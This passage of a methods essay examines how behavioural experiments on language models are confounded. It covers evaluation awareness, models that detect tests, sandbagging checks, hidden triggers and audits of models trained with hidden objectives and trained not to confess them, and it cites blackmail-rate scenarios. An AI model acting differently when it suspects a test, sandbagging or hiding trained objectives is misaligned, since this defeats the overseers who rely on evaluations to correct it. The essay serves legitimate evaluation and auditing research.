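These experiments assume that researchers may do things to a model that they may not do to a child. Researchers train models on mutilated language, make them forget their first language or train them to be malicious, and then delete them. They usually do this without asking an ethics committee, because they assume that models cannot suffer. Some philosophers doubt that this will remain a safe assumption. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, 2024) argues that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious in the near future, and that companies should start assessing their systems for signs of consciousness. *Artificial Suffering* (Thomas Metzinger, 2021) calls for a ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. The concern is weak for a network of 67 million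 weights trained only on Wikipedia. It is harder to dismiss for large models, particularly if researchers succeed in making them develop more as children do. A model enough like a child to answer every question about how children learn might also share the traits that would make it wrong to experiment on a child.

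## Which confounds of psychology disappear and which remain

A researcher who can copy and reset her subjects should be able to rule out many of the alternative explanations that trouble psychologists. Campbell and Stanley (1963) drew up the best-known list of these explanations in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*. They put internal validity (whether the treatment made a difference in the experiment) ahead of external validity (whether the result also holds for other people and settings). The table lists seven of their threats to internal validity and five other problems, with a verdict on each for experiments on language models.

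| Confound | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| History: outside events between measurements | Removed | Nothing happens to a saved copy between runs |
| Maturation: changes that come with time | Removed | The weights don't change with time |
| Testing: an earlier test affects a later one | Removed | A fresh copy has no record of the earlier test |
| Instrumentation: the measure or the scorer changes | Reduced | One scorer can mark every transcript in a single batch, but the scorer is often a model |
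| Regression to the mean: extreme results drift back | Reduced | Chance still produces extreme results, but repeat runs cost little |
| Selection: the groups differed beforehand | Removed | Copies of one model are identical |
| Drop-out: some subjects don't finish | Reduced | Copies can't leave, but they can refuse to answer |
| Order effects: one treatment affects the next | Removed | Each treatment gets its own copy |
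| Experimenter expectancy | Reduced | Only text reaches the model, and the researcher can read all of it |
| Demand characteristics: cues to the purpose of the experiment | Unchanged | Every copy reads the same cues |
| Extrapolation: the subject has read how people respond | Worse | The training text describes many of psychology's tests and findings |
| Tests that measure something else in this subject | Worse | Psychologists checked their tests on people |

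### What a saved copy removes

A saved copy of an AI model does not change between two runs, so it avoids three confounds that affect studies of people: history, maturation and testing. Campbell and Stanley used "history" for outside events that could change subjects during a study. In 1940, for example, France fell while students in one study were reading Nazi propaganda, and Campbell and Stanley thought the news was a more likely cause of the change in the students' attitudes than the propaganda. Maturation covers getting older, hungrier or more tired. Testing is the effect of taking a test on later scores; people who take an intelligence test a second time can gain three to five IQ points on average without learning which answers they got wrong.

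When a researcher compares pupils who took a speed-reading course with pupils who didn't, the two groups may have differed from the start. This problem, called selection, disappears with copies of one model because they start out the same. Order effects disappear too. Campbell and Stanley warn that when the same people get several treatments, the effects of the earlier ones usually can't be erased. A psychologist can vary the order and hope that the effects balance out, but a researcher with copies can give each treatment to a copy that has had no other treatment.

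These gains are smaller than they look because, according to Campbell and Stanley, random assignment to treatment and control groups already controls all the threats to internal validity on their list. Copying adds precision, because two copies are identical while two random groups are alike only on average, and it lets the researcher try many treatments on one subject. But Campbell and Stanley were unsure whether even a randomised experiment could show how people behave outside one, and copying doesn't settle that question for models.

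Some of the other threats need a little care even with copies. Campbell and Stanley illustrate regression to the mean with invented scores that average 10 on two tests, with a correlation of 0.5 between them. The pupils who scored 7 on the first test average 8.5 on the second, although nobody has taught them anything. When the spread of scores is the same both times,

expected second score = mean + r × (first score − mean)

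where r is the correlation. Here that gives 10 + 0.5 × (7 − 10) = 8.5.

The same thing happens with prompts. Suppose a researcher runs 500 prompts ten times each, and every prompt has a 10 per cent chance of making the model cheat. By chance, about six prompts will show cheating in at least four of their ten runs. If she adds a warning to those six and runs them again, the rate will probably fall to around 10 per cent even if the warning does nothing, and the warning will seem to have worked. She can avoid this mistake just by rerunning the same six prompts without the warning.

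Instrumentation is a problem when, for example, a teacher marks essays more strictly at the end of the year than at the beginning. Campbell and Stanley suggest shuffling the two sets of essays together and not telling the marker which is which. A researcher can do the same with an AI's transcripts, even years later if she has kept them.

### What the experimenter expects

Experimenters can also influence their subjects without meaning to. *On the Social Psychology of the Psychological Experiment* (Rosenthal, 1963) describes three studies in which 30 experimenters showed photographs of faces to about 375 people, who rated how successful each face looked on a scale from −10 to +10. Rosenthal and his colleagues told half the experimenters to expect an average rating of about +5 and the other half to expect −5. All the experimenters read out the same instructions, but in each study, every experimenter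 who expected high ratings got a higher average than any who expected low ones.

An experimenter's expectations can also affect how rats perform. Rosenthal gave each of twelve psychology students five rats of the same strain. He told half the students that their rats came from stock bred to be good at mazes, and the other half that theirs came from poor stock. The written instructions, printed in Rosenthal and Fode (1963), presented the exercise as a repeat of earlier findings. In this study and a similar one, the supposedly bright rats learned better. When the students in one of the studies were told the truth, those with "dull" rats were interested to learn how the others had been fooled, but insisted that their own rat really was dull.

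An experimenter's hopes can affect how roughly she handles an animal or whether she smiles when a person gives the right answer. They can't influence a language model during the run if the text is the same in both conditions apart from the treatment. They can still affect the results beforehand, when she chooses the wording, and afterwards, when she scores the replies.

Experimenter expectancy effects can also return through another model. An auditor model like Petri's is told what misconduct to look for, and it writes its own messages to the model under test. If it also has information about which condition a run belongs to, it could bias the results much as Rosenthal's students did. Medical researchers address this problem by not telling doctors or patients who gets the drug, and a researcher can similarly give the auditor identical instructions in both conditions.

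### How removed confounds come back

If a researcher leaves an agent's memory file in place between tests, the agent has a record of the first test when it takes the second, so testing and order effects return. Changes over time also become a confound again if a provider updates a closed model without announcing it.

A model's refusals can act like participants dropping out of a study. Suppose a model gives harmful advice in 30 of 100 runs, whether or not the prompt contains a threat, but the threat also makes it refuse in 40 runs that would otherwise have been harmless. If the researcher discards the refusals, 30 of the remaining 60 runs contain harmful advice, so the threat appears to have raised the rate from 30 to 50 per cent. Schulz and Scheuber recommend reporting the refusal rate in each condition and recalculating the difference on the runs that did answer. In this example, the recalculated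 difference would be misleading without the refusal rates.

When a model judges the replies, its provider may change it between the first batch and the second, and the changed model may score more strictly. The judge may also infer from the transcript which condition it is scoring. Schulz and Scheuber suggest checking the judge against human raters, or having people score the replies without knowing the condition.

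### When the subject recognises a test

Even without these problems, the subject may work out what the experiment is for. *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962) calls the cues that convey the experimenter's hypothesis to the subject "demand characteristics". Orne asked some acquaintances for a favour and others to take part in an experiment, then told both groups to do five push-ups. The first group typically asked "Why?" and the second "Where?"

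Orne also tested whether such cues could produce results by themselves. Researchers had reported disturbing effects in volunteers isolated from sights and sounds. Orne and his colleague Karl Scheibe left people for four hours in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, ice water and a sandwich. Some had signed release forms and had a red panic button. Ten others had no button and believed they were only the control group. The group with the button did worse on 13 of 14 measures, in line with the hypothesis, although neither group underwent sensory deprivation.

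Evaluation awareness is the closest counterpart in a language model. The model need not share a student volunteer's wish to help science, but its guess about a test's purpose can still affect what it does. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a November 2026 study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared six models' behaviour on a test of whether they respect warnings with their behaviour in similar real sessions of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

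All six models did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. Their reasoning mentioned being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test runs, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real sessions. Models succeeded in 61.3 per cent of the runs in which they correctly guessed the aim of the test, but in only 22.8 per cent of those in which they thought it was testing resistance to malicious instructions, presumably because a model that thinks a warning is a trick will ignore it.

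Here the test made the models look worse than they were, whereas people usually worry that models will behave better when they know they are in a test. But Hsu and Arnesen concede that they could match the tests to real sessions only roughly. They also did not assign the guesses at random, so the models may have had easier tasks in the runs where they guessed correctly.

#### Three ways to measure it

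*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) divides existing measures of evaluation awareness into three kinds. One is to ask the model whether an exchange is a test. In 2025, leading models answered such questions well above chance. But a model that recognises a test when asked may not have thought about it before the question.

She can instead have a judge search the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested. Companies usually report this measure in their system cards, the documents they publish with new models, but it misses anything the model doesn't write down. Donnelly and colleagues cite a comparison by UK AISI of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested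 without prompting in only 2.3 per cent of cases, compared with 11.0 per cent for Opus 4.5, so someone who saw only the unprompted remarks would have thought that awareness was falling.

The third way is to look for awareness in the model's internal activity. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was talking to a real user or an AI evaluator. They averaged the difference in internal activity:

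v = (1/16) Σ [a(real user) − a(evaluator)]

where a is the list of values inside the model at the last token of the prompt. The further a new prompt's values lie in the direction of v, the more the prompt resembles ordinary use.

This score separated ordinary chats from test questions in all six open models tested. Given a random example of each, it ranked them correctly more than 70 per cent of the time at the best layer of the network. But at least 93.9 per cent of each model's replies to an honesty test showed no sign of awareness of being tested, and the score hardly predicted which ones did. The two sets of prompts also differ in subject and style, so the score may partly reflect what test questions look like rather than recognition of a test.

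To try to determine what such scores measure, Donnelly and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model to give a visible sign of test awareness. The model added the symbol § to its answer whenever it classified a prompt as a test, and was trained never to mention the test in its reasoning. They then tried three families of methods for reading the model's internal activity, including ten scores broadly similar to Heidari's. None of the methods reliably predicted when the symbol would appear.

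This is discouraging, but the symbol is an imperfect measure of awareness. When the prompt stated the model's family, the symbol appeared on 99.7 per cent of questions from a well-known exam, but on only 5.0 per cent of dangerous requests and 0.2 per cent of scenarios designed to elicit misconduct. It therefore seems to mark exam questions more than safety tests. A method that detected suspicion of safety tests could fail when judged against the symbol, although some of the methods that failed had been built to detect exam questions.

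The newest models seem to recognise tests more often, so a setting that one generation takes as real may not fool the next. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's review of OpenAI's system card from November 2026, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* reports that awareness is also much higher in Google's latest model, though the evidence on how far this affected the results is mixed. Infobae reports that OpenAI expects the trend to continue because stronger models are better at spotting invented data and inconsistent replies from tools.

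#### Suppressing awareness from inside

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can try to reduce its awareness of being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. They do this by steering, which means adding a direction such as v to that activity, or subtracting it, while the model writes. When Heidari and colleagues steered four models towards the "evaluator" side, the models generally talked more about being tested.

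Anthropic suppressed evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 to measure the effect on misconduct. The model became modestly more likely to help with misuse and to follow harmful instructions from a developer, while other behaviour changed little, according to a passage of the system card that thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's results for a later model, Mythos Preview, reports similar results. Steering increased cooperation with misuse but had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation, and the steered model still misbehaved less than an unsteered Opus 4.6.

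Ordinary tests may somewhat understate how willing these models are to assist with misuse. But Anthropic points out that the model may wonder whether it is being tested as part of recognising a suspicious request, and it might do this with real users too. If so, steering the model away from that thought removes some of its ordinary caution and overstates the risk. Like many edits to a prompt, steering can be a fat-handed intervention, meaning that it changes more than its target. It also reduced what Opus 4.6 said about being tested more than it reduced any unspoken awareness, so a small change in behaviour doesn't show that awareness matters little.

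Experiments that edit a model's written reasoning have produced conflicting results. Donnelly and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which adding or removing remarks about a test changed how often a model acted covertly, and a 2026 study in which such edits had little or no effect on the answers of open models.

#### Why copies and resets don't help

Resetting a model erases any memory of earlier tests, but the model can still recognise a new test from cues in the prompt. A psychologist can look for volunteers who have never heard of her experiment, but a researcher can't avoid the problem by switching to another copy of the model, because every copy receives the same prompt and has the same weights, which hold the ability to recognise tests. Heidari and colleagues found a difference between test questions and ordinary chats even in models that had not yet been trained as assistants, so the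 difference seems to come partly from training on general text.

Since both conditions contain the same cues, one might expect the effect of awareness to cancel out. It needn't. Let a be the share of runs in which the model suspects a test, u the rate of blackmail when it suspects nothing, and v the rate when it does. Then

observed rate = (1 − a)u + av

Suppose a threat raises the blackmail rate from 10 to 30 per cent in runs where the model doesn't suspect the scene is contrived, and from 2 to 4 per cent in runs where it does. The threat also makes the scene look more contrived, so the share of suspicious runs rises from 40 to 80 per cent. The overall blackmail rate then rises from 6.8 per cent (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2) to 9.2 per cent (0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 4). The measured effect is 2.4 points, compared with 20 for an unsuspecting model, and running more copies would only make the 2.4 more precise.

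Researchers can't just discard the runs in which a model says it suspects a test, because some suspicion goes unspoken and the remaining runs may differ in other ways. Comparing tests with records of real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, at least shows how much a model's behavior in a test differs from its behavior in use. Heidari and colleagues report one case in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

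### Answers the training text already contains

A model can give a misleading answer without suspecting a test. Schulz and Scheuber discuss a 2025 experiment in which Ben-Zion and colleagues gave GPT-4 the 20 questions of a clinical anxiety scale. GPT-4 scored in the range that indicates little or no anxiety in people. After reading about a traumatic event, such as a car accident or a military ambush, it scored in the high range. When a relaxation text followed the story, the score fell between the two, which Ben-Zion and colleagues attributed to the relaxation exercise.

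But GPT-4 had learned to predict text, including clinical textbooks, questionnaires and people's accounts of their own fears. It could have predicted a frightened person's answers without being in a state like fear. Schulz and Scheuber call this the extrapolation explanation. Running the questionnaire on an untouched copy doesn't rule it out, because the copy wasn't given the ambush story and so wouldn't be expected to produce a frightened person's answers under this explanation either.

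#### Asking other models to forecast the result

Schulz and Scheuber propose a test called a forecast probe:

1. Choose at least two models from developers other than the subject's, if possible including one trained before the study appeared.
2. Show them the text that the subject will read, and explain what the experimenter will measure.
3. Ask them to predict the result for a person who has read the text and for a model that has read it, using several wordings.
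4. Run the experiment many times and compare the results with the forecasts.

Orne did something very similar with people. He explained an experiment to volunteers without putting them through it, then had them answer the final tests as if they had taken part. If their answers matched those of the real subjects, the cues alone might have produced the result.

Schulz and Scheuber tried the probe on the anxiety experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. All three predicted that a person's score would rise after the traumatic stories and fall after the relaxation texts. They got the size of these changes roughly right but didn't reproduce the score in each condition. All three said they didn't know the published study, but this is weak evidence that they hadn't learned from it, since a model may have learned from a text that it can't recall on request.

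The experiment therefore can't distinguish an anxious model from one that continues a familiar kind of story. It doesn't show that GPT-4 lacked anything like anxiety either, because a model with such a state would give the same answers. Most people could predict that a story about an ambush will make readers more anxious, but that doesn't lead anyone to conclude that the readers are faking. We have other reasons to think that people feel anxiety, starting with our own experience, whereas with a model we have to rely mostly on the questionnaire.

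Schulz and Scheuber treat a failed forecast as a reason to look inside the model, not as evidence of a state, because a forecast can miss for dull reasons such as the wording. When they repeated the experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell further in repeated runs after the relaxation texts than any forecast had predicted. They have tried the probe on only one published result, so nobody knows how often it would rule out a genuine state.

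#### When training caused the change

The forecast probe needs a text that other models can read, so when training has changed the weights, Schulz and Scheuber suggest using a told copy. This is the model from before training, with the training examples or a description of the training in its context. For the model that Betley and colleagues fine-tuned on insecure code, the told copy would be the original GPT-4o with examples of the code in its prompt. If the told copy also said that AI should enslave humans, reading the examples would be enough to produce the effect.

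If it didn't, the training would seem to have done something that reading can't. Before concluding this, the researcher has to check that the copy can use such a description on another task, because a small model may just ignore it. Even then, Schulz and Scheuber consider this weaker evidence than a failed forecast, since reading an example and training on it may have different effects.

In an audit of 43 studies, most compared the machine with an identical copy, but only 11 also established what kind of change had occurred and how long it lasted. None of those on machines trained on text used a forecast or a told copy to rule out the extrapolation explanation. In 13 studies, the data favoured an explanation that involved no human process. In one experiment, chatbots playing a losing slot machine appeared to develop an illusion of control, but half the prompts had hinted that the slot machine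 might have hidden patterns, and the illusion was strongest with those prompts.

Two language models coded the studies, and no human has checked their work. The models agreed closely on how to classify the studies, but less closely on whether each study had ruled out alternative explanations. The finding that no study ran a forecast or a told copy is fairly reliable, because it requires little judgment.

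#### The case for using models as patients

Wekenborg and colleagues are more hopeful, and propose using language models to study mental disorders and to test psychological treatments before they are tried on people. In a 2026 study that Schulz and Scheuber discuss at length, they used written scenarios to induce sadness, anxiety and other emotions in several models, then lowered the models' ratings of those emotions with a written mindfulness exercise. They argue that a model might be useful even if it feels nothing, just as a rodent can inform research on schizophrenia although it may not have delusions like a patient's. An experimenter can also return a model to its starting state at any time.

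Schulz and Scheuber reply that a rat has never read about its disorder, so a rat that fails to escape escapable shocks after receiving inescapable ones isn't following a description of helplessness. They also point out that in Wekenborg and colleagues' data, the mindfulness exercise more than halved the ratings of models in which nobody had induced an emotion, so it may have lowered the ratings whether or not there was anything to treat. Wekenborg and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have been following expected narratives.

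Schulz and Scheuber accept that such trials could be useful as forecasts of how patients will respond, which researchers can check against trials on people. Treating the trials as forecasts seems the better reading of the results so far. A model can forecast accurately without having the disorder, but the trial then shows only what the model predicts about patients. A treatment that works for reasons nobody has written about might therefore fail in the trial.

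Researchers may be able to avoid the problem by never describing the state to the model. Schulz and Scheuber cite an experiment by Olsson and Phelps in which some people received a shock after seeing a certain face, others watched somebody else receive one, and others were only told to expect one. All three groups reacted to the face when they could see it. When it appeared too briefly to be seen consciously, only the first two groups reacted. Being told about a shock had a different effect from experiencing one, but only an unusual measure revealed the difference.

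Schulz ran a comparable experiment on pairs of identical copies of a small language model. Both copies in a pair took the same actions and got the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on its actions. That copy later learned a new task faster in all 16 pairs. Nothing in the training described helplessness. However, Schulz didn't run a told copy, so he and Scheuber class their result as untested.

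### Tests designed for people

A questionnaire may measure something different in a model than in people, even if the model has never read about the questionnaire. Psychologists trust an anxiety scale partly because people who agree with one anxious statement tend to agree with the others, and because their scores correlate with their behavior. Schulz and Scheuber want researchers to check that both hold in the model, and that the score isn't already near the end of the scale in the direction under test. They cite a review by Löhn and colleagues of 25 studies that gave psychological tests to language models. Most of the studies had checked neither whether the test worked as it does in people nor whether it was in the training text.

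A questionnaire's format can produce a score by itself. Suppose a scale has ten statements about feeling tense and ten about feeling calm, each answered from 1 to 4, with the calm ones scored in reverse. A model that strongly agrees with everything scores 10 × 4 + 10 × 1 = 50 out of 80, and so does one that strongly disagrees with everything. Both appear moderately anxious, but neither score measures anxiety. A model may also favour whichever option comes first, so the researcher should vary the order of the options.

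If the model read the test during training, it may reproduce answers it has seen. Starting a fresh copy doesn't help, because what the model read is in its weights. Schulz and Scheuber recommend paraphrasing the questions or writing new ones. But if the score changes, the model may have memorised the original or may be sensitive to wording in general. Testing several paraphrases helps separate these causes. If their scores agree and only the published version's score differs, memorisation is the more likely cause.

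Some checks that psychologists use on people may transfer to AI models better than the tests they accompany. When neuropsychologists suspect a patient of faking a bad memory, they may use a recognition test with two options per question. A patient who remembers nothing should get about half the answers right by guessing, and has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of getting two or fewer right out of 20. A patient who scores that low probably knows the answers and is avoiding them. A researcher who suspects a model of sandbagging could use the same test.

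But the researcher would have to rule out a consistent mistake. Some of McCoy and colleagues' versions of BERT got every question about swapped subjects and objects wrong without hiding anything.

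## What behavioural experiments can show without access to the inside

A researcher who wants to know whether a model is hiding what it knows or has learned a wrong rule has to infer something about the model's inside from its outputs. The mathematician Edward Moore studied the limits of this kind of inference in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956). His machines are far simpler than a language model, so he could prove what an experimenter can and can't learn about them from outside.

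### A machine with four states

One of Moore's machines has four states, which we can call A, B, C and D. It displays the output of whatever state it is in, and the experimenter can give it one of two inputs, 0 or 1, to move it to another state:

| State | Output | After input 0 | After input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | D (output 1) | C (output 0) |
| B | 0 | A (output 0) | C (output 0) |
| C | 0 | D (output 1) | D (output 1) |
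| D | 1 | B (output 0) | B (output 0) |

Suppose a researcher has this table and wants to know which state the machine was in when she found it. If it displays 1, it was in D. If it displays 0, she has to try an input. Input 0 sends both A and C to D, after which no further input can show which of the two it started in. Input 1 sends both A and B to C, with the same result. For any pair of states, some experiment can tell them apart, but no single run is sure to identify the starting state.

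*Inexhaustible uncertainty* likens this to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, by which the more precisely a particle's position is measured, the less precisely its momentum can be known. The cause is easier to see in Moore's machine. *Finite automata models of quantized systems* explains that an input can reveal one property of the starting state while moving the machine to a state that no longer depends on where it started.

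With two copies of the machine in the same state, the researcher can avoid this difficulty by giving input 0 to one copy and input 1 to the other. If the machine started in A, the copies display 1 and 0. If it started in B, both display 0, and if it started in C, both display 1. *Computational universes* makes the general point that an experimenter who can throw away a used machine and take a fresh copy no longer has to choose between measurements.

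A psychologist has only one copy of each person or animal she studies, but someone studying a shop's chatbot can open two fresh conversations and start one with a compliment and the other with an insult, even though she can't see the shop's instructions to the chatbot.

### Many machines behind the same answers

Without the table, the researcher has to infer the machine from its answers. Moore proved that however many experiments she runs on copies of it, other machines would have given the same answers so far but would give different ones in some further experiment. For example, a machine might behave like hers for the first thousand inputs and then do something else. *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (2012) concludes from this that a finite set of observations can show that a system has at least a certain number of states, but never that it has no more.

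This limit disappears if the experimenter knows the maximum size of the machine. If it has at most four states and two possible inputs, and she can always restart it from the same state, a sequence of six inputs is long enough to reveal any difference between two such machines. Together, the two machines have at most eight states, which can be grouped by output. Allowing one more input either splits at least one group, because some of its states now give different outputs, or shows that no longer experiment will split any. There are at least two groups at the start and there can be at most eight, so the groups can split at most six times. If she tries all 64 sequences of six inputs on fresh copies, only one pattern of behaviour will fit the results.

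By the same reasoning, a machine with 20 states requires testing all sequences of 38 inputs, of which there are about 275 billion. A language model with a limited context also has a finite number of states, so a bound exists for it too, but the bound is of no practical use because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens already allows 10^15 different three-token prompts.

In *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (1987), Dana Angluin gave a much faster method for a learner who has a teacher. The learner can ask what the machine outputs after any sequence of inputs from its starting state. It can also propose a complete description of the machine to the teacher, who either confirms it or supplies a sequence on which the description is wrong. Each correction reveals at least one more state, so the learner needs fewer corrections than the machine has states. The total number of questions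 grows only as a polynomial in the number of states and the length of the longest sequence the teacher supplies.

Angluin's questions require a learner who can reset the machine. In *Inference of Finite Automata Using Homing Sequences* (1993), Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire did without resets. A homing sequence is a series of inputs whose outputs let the learner work out the machine's current state, whatever state it started in. In Moore's machine, a single input of 0 is enough. If the display goes from 0 to 1, the machine is now in D; if it stays at 0, the machine is in A; and if it goes from 1 to 0, the machine is in B. The learner therefore knows the present state even when she can't recover the original one, and can steer the machine from there. A learner who doesn't yet have the table must discover such a sequence while learning the machine, which takes more questions.

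Rivest and Schapire's method needs a machine that can always return to any state it has left. People don't meet this condition because they remember, and a language model doesn't have to because a new conversation resets it. But no researcher has the teacher in Angluin's method, who knows where a description is wrong. Angluin suggested replacing the teacher with random tests, which give the learner a description that is probably nearly right for inputs drawn in the same way as the tests but may be badly wrong for others.

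These results are for machines without randomness, so they apply to a language model only if the researcher holds the sampling noise fixed. Phillips, in *Computability and Probabilistic machines*, quotes Moore as saying that his approach might extend to probabilistic machines but that he would not attempt it.

### When no test of behaviour can decide

Enough testing would distinguish the rival machines in Moore's proof, but some machines differ internally in ways that no test can reveal. Calude, Calude and Khoussainov (1996), in *Deterministic Automata*, draw two machines that give the same answers to every series of inputs, although neither can reproduce the other's internal steps. They also prove that among all machines with a given behaviour, the smallest is unique apart from the names of its states, and they construct it from responses alone. So a researcher with unlimited tests could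 in principle find the smallest machine that does what hers does. She couldn't be sure that hers works the same way, because it might have spare states or take a longer route to the same answers.

Psychologists met this problem in a dispute about mental images. In 1971, Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of drawings of solid objects and asked whether the two were the same object seen from different angles. The larger the angle between the two views, the longer people took, as if they were turning a picture in their heads at a steady speed. But they would take just as long if they instead stored a list of facts about where each part of the object points and updated the list a few degrees at a time.

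In *Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (1978), John Anderson argued that for any theory of how the mind represents something and operates on that representation, another theory can make the same predictions with a different representation and compensating operations. He concluded that without decisive physiological evidence, behaviour could not settle whether mental images are pictures or descriptions.

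The argument is sound, but the rival theory it guarantees is often a poor one. The general way to build it is to translate the new representation into the old one, perform the old operation and translate back, so the new theory still contains the old one. A scientist may reasonably prefer the theory that doesn't need these extra steps. But that preference rests on simplicity, and neither evolution nor the training of a neural network necessarily produces the simplest mechanism.

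For many purposes, it doesn't matter which mechanism produces a model's behaviour. A company can test whether a model will leak customers' data without knowing how the model represents customers. The mechanism starts to matter when the company wants to predict what the model will do in a situation unlike any it has tested, because two mechanisms that produce the same behaviour on every tested input may produce different behaviour on a new one.

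### What outputs have revealed about real networks

Anyone who knows a neural network's general design can infer more from its outputs than Moore's theorems guarantee for an arbitrary machine. In 2020, Nicholas Carlini and two colleagues recovered nearly all of the roughly 100,000 weights in a network that classified handwritten digits, just by choosing inputs and reading the outputs.

Carlini and a larger group then turned to commercial language models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). They worked out the internal width of several OpenAI models, which is how many numbers a model uses to represent each token. They also recovered the final layer of weights from two of the older, smaller models for under $20. The companies concerned then restricted what customers could obtain through their interfaces, so the result describes what was possible before those changes.

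Even there, Carlini and colleagues could determine the final layer only up to a change of coordinates, a limit that Moore or Anderson would recognise. Transforming the final layer and adjusting the earlier layers to match leaves the model's outputs unchanged. The part they recovered was also small and has little to do with the questions that interest psychologists. For example, a model's width doesn't show whether it would blackmail an executive.

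### Clean runs and untried triggers

A behavioural test that finds nothing wrong is hard to interpret. Suppose a researcher runs a model n times and it never misbehaves. The highest failure rate p that is still reasonably compatible with this is the one at which n clean runs would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

If a model fails in none of n independent runs, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its failure rate is p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n for large n, or about 3/n. After 3,000 runs without a failure, an experimenter can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 0.1 per cent. For a model that has ten million conversations a day, that still allows up to 10,000 failures daily.

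The more serious limitation is that the bound applies only to prompts drawn in the same way as the ones she tested. Imagine a lock that opens to one ten-digit code of zeros and ones. The other 1,023 codes all produce the same refusal, so someone who tries a few hundred of them may learn nothing about what is behind the door. A model can have a behaviour of this kind, one that appears only when the user mentions a certain company or the date is after a certain day. Let w be the share of real conversations that contain the trigger, p1 the failure rate with it and p0 the failure rate without it. Then

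failure rate in use = w × p1 + (1 − w) × p0

If none of her prompts contains the trigger, her experiment estimates p0 and gives no information at all about p1.

An experimenter looking for a rare trigger of some behaviour can improve her chances of finding it by drawing test prompts from real conversations. If the trigger appears in one conversation in 10,000, a sample of 3,000 has a 26 per cent chance of containing it. Running the same 3,000 prompts a hundred times each would not raise that chance. If the trigger is a phrase that someone secretly planted in the training data, it may never turn up in an ordinary sample.

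### Auditing a model with something to hide

Researchers have measured how well people and programs find hidden behaviour with different kinds of access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to do whatever would supposedly earn high scores from reward models, the programs that grade replies during training. This included adding chocolate to recipes that don't call for it. Four teams who knew nothing about the training tried to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded. The fourth could only send the model text and read its replies, and it failed.

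The fourth team's failure is weaker evidence for the value of mechanistic access than it seems, because the team also lacked the training data, and searching those data was one way the other teams made progress. Only one team worked under these conditions, so its failure may also have been bad luck. In another 2025 game, auditors who saw only inputs and outputs also could not reliably identify the models that were sandbagging.

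Human auditors can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI investigator, built on Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, which started afresh each time. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and was further trained not to confess it. The investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. An attempt counted as successful if any of the investigator's ten final guesses was right, which is a generous rule.

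| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Access it needs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Text in and out | 35.5% |
| Reports of conversations run by Petri | Text in and out | 30.9% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's reply | Control of the text format | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's next message | Control of the text format | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue plain text | Control of the text format | 58.0% |
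| Steering the model towards honesty | Internal activity | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't require access to the model's internals. They do require more than an ordinary chat window, because the researcher must be able to write text in the model's place or drop the chat format altogether. They worked well only when a helper model wrote many varied prompts for them. When the investigator had the same techniques but no helper model, it did no better than with plain chat. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text continuation, the investigator never tried it.

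Tools that read or altered internal activity had mixed results. Sheshadri and colleagues implanted some of the behaviours with documents that described them and others with conversations that demonstrated them. On models trained with documents and given the milder training against confession, five such tools raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with the tougher training, they made the investigator slightly less successful. The hardest models to investigate had learned from demonstrations and had the tougher training, and on these no tool of either kind raised the success rate by more than about two percentage points.

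In one case, the investigator had to discover that a model was biased against AI regulation. With chat alone, it succeeded in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, which breaks internal activity down into labelled features, it succeeded in 8. With an activation oracle, a second model trained to answer questions about the first one's activity, it succeeded in 14. Reading internal activity can therefore provide a good lead, but prompts written by a helper did just as well, succeeding in 15 runs. This was also one of the 12 models on which Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools, so all the tools may do less well on other models.

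Another hidden behaviour has a trigger. The model gives only positive feedback to anyone who works at Anthropic and treats everybody else normally. The investigator rarely noticed this with chat alone, and none of the tools that used internal activity helped. The reading tools took the activity from 50 general prompts, so they probably had the same coverage problem as the chat. If nobody in those prompts claims to work at Anthropic, the part of the network that responds to such a claim may show nothing unusual. The weights contain the behaviour even when nothing triggers it, but these tools examined only activity.

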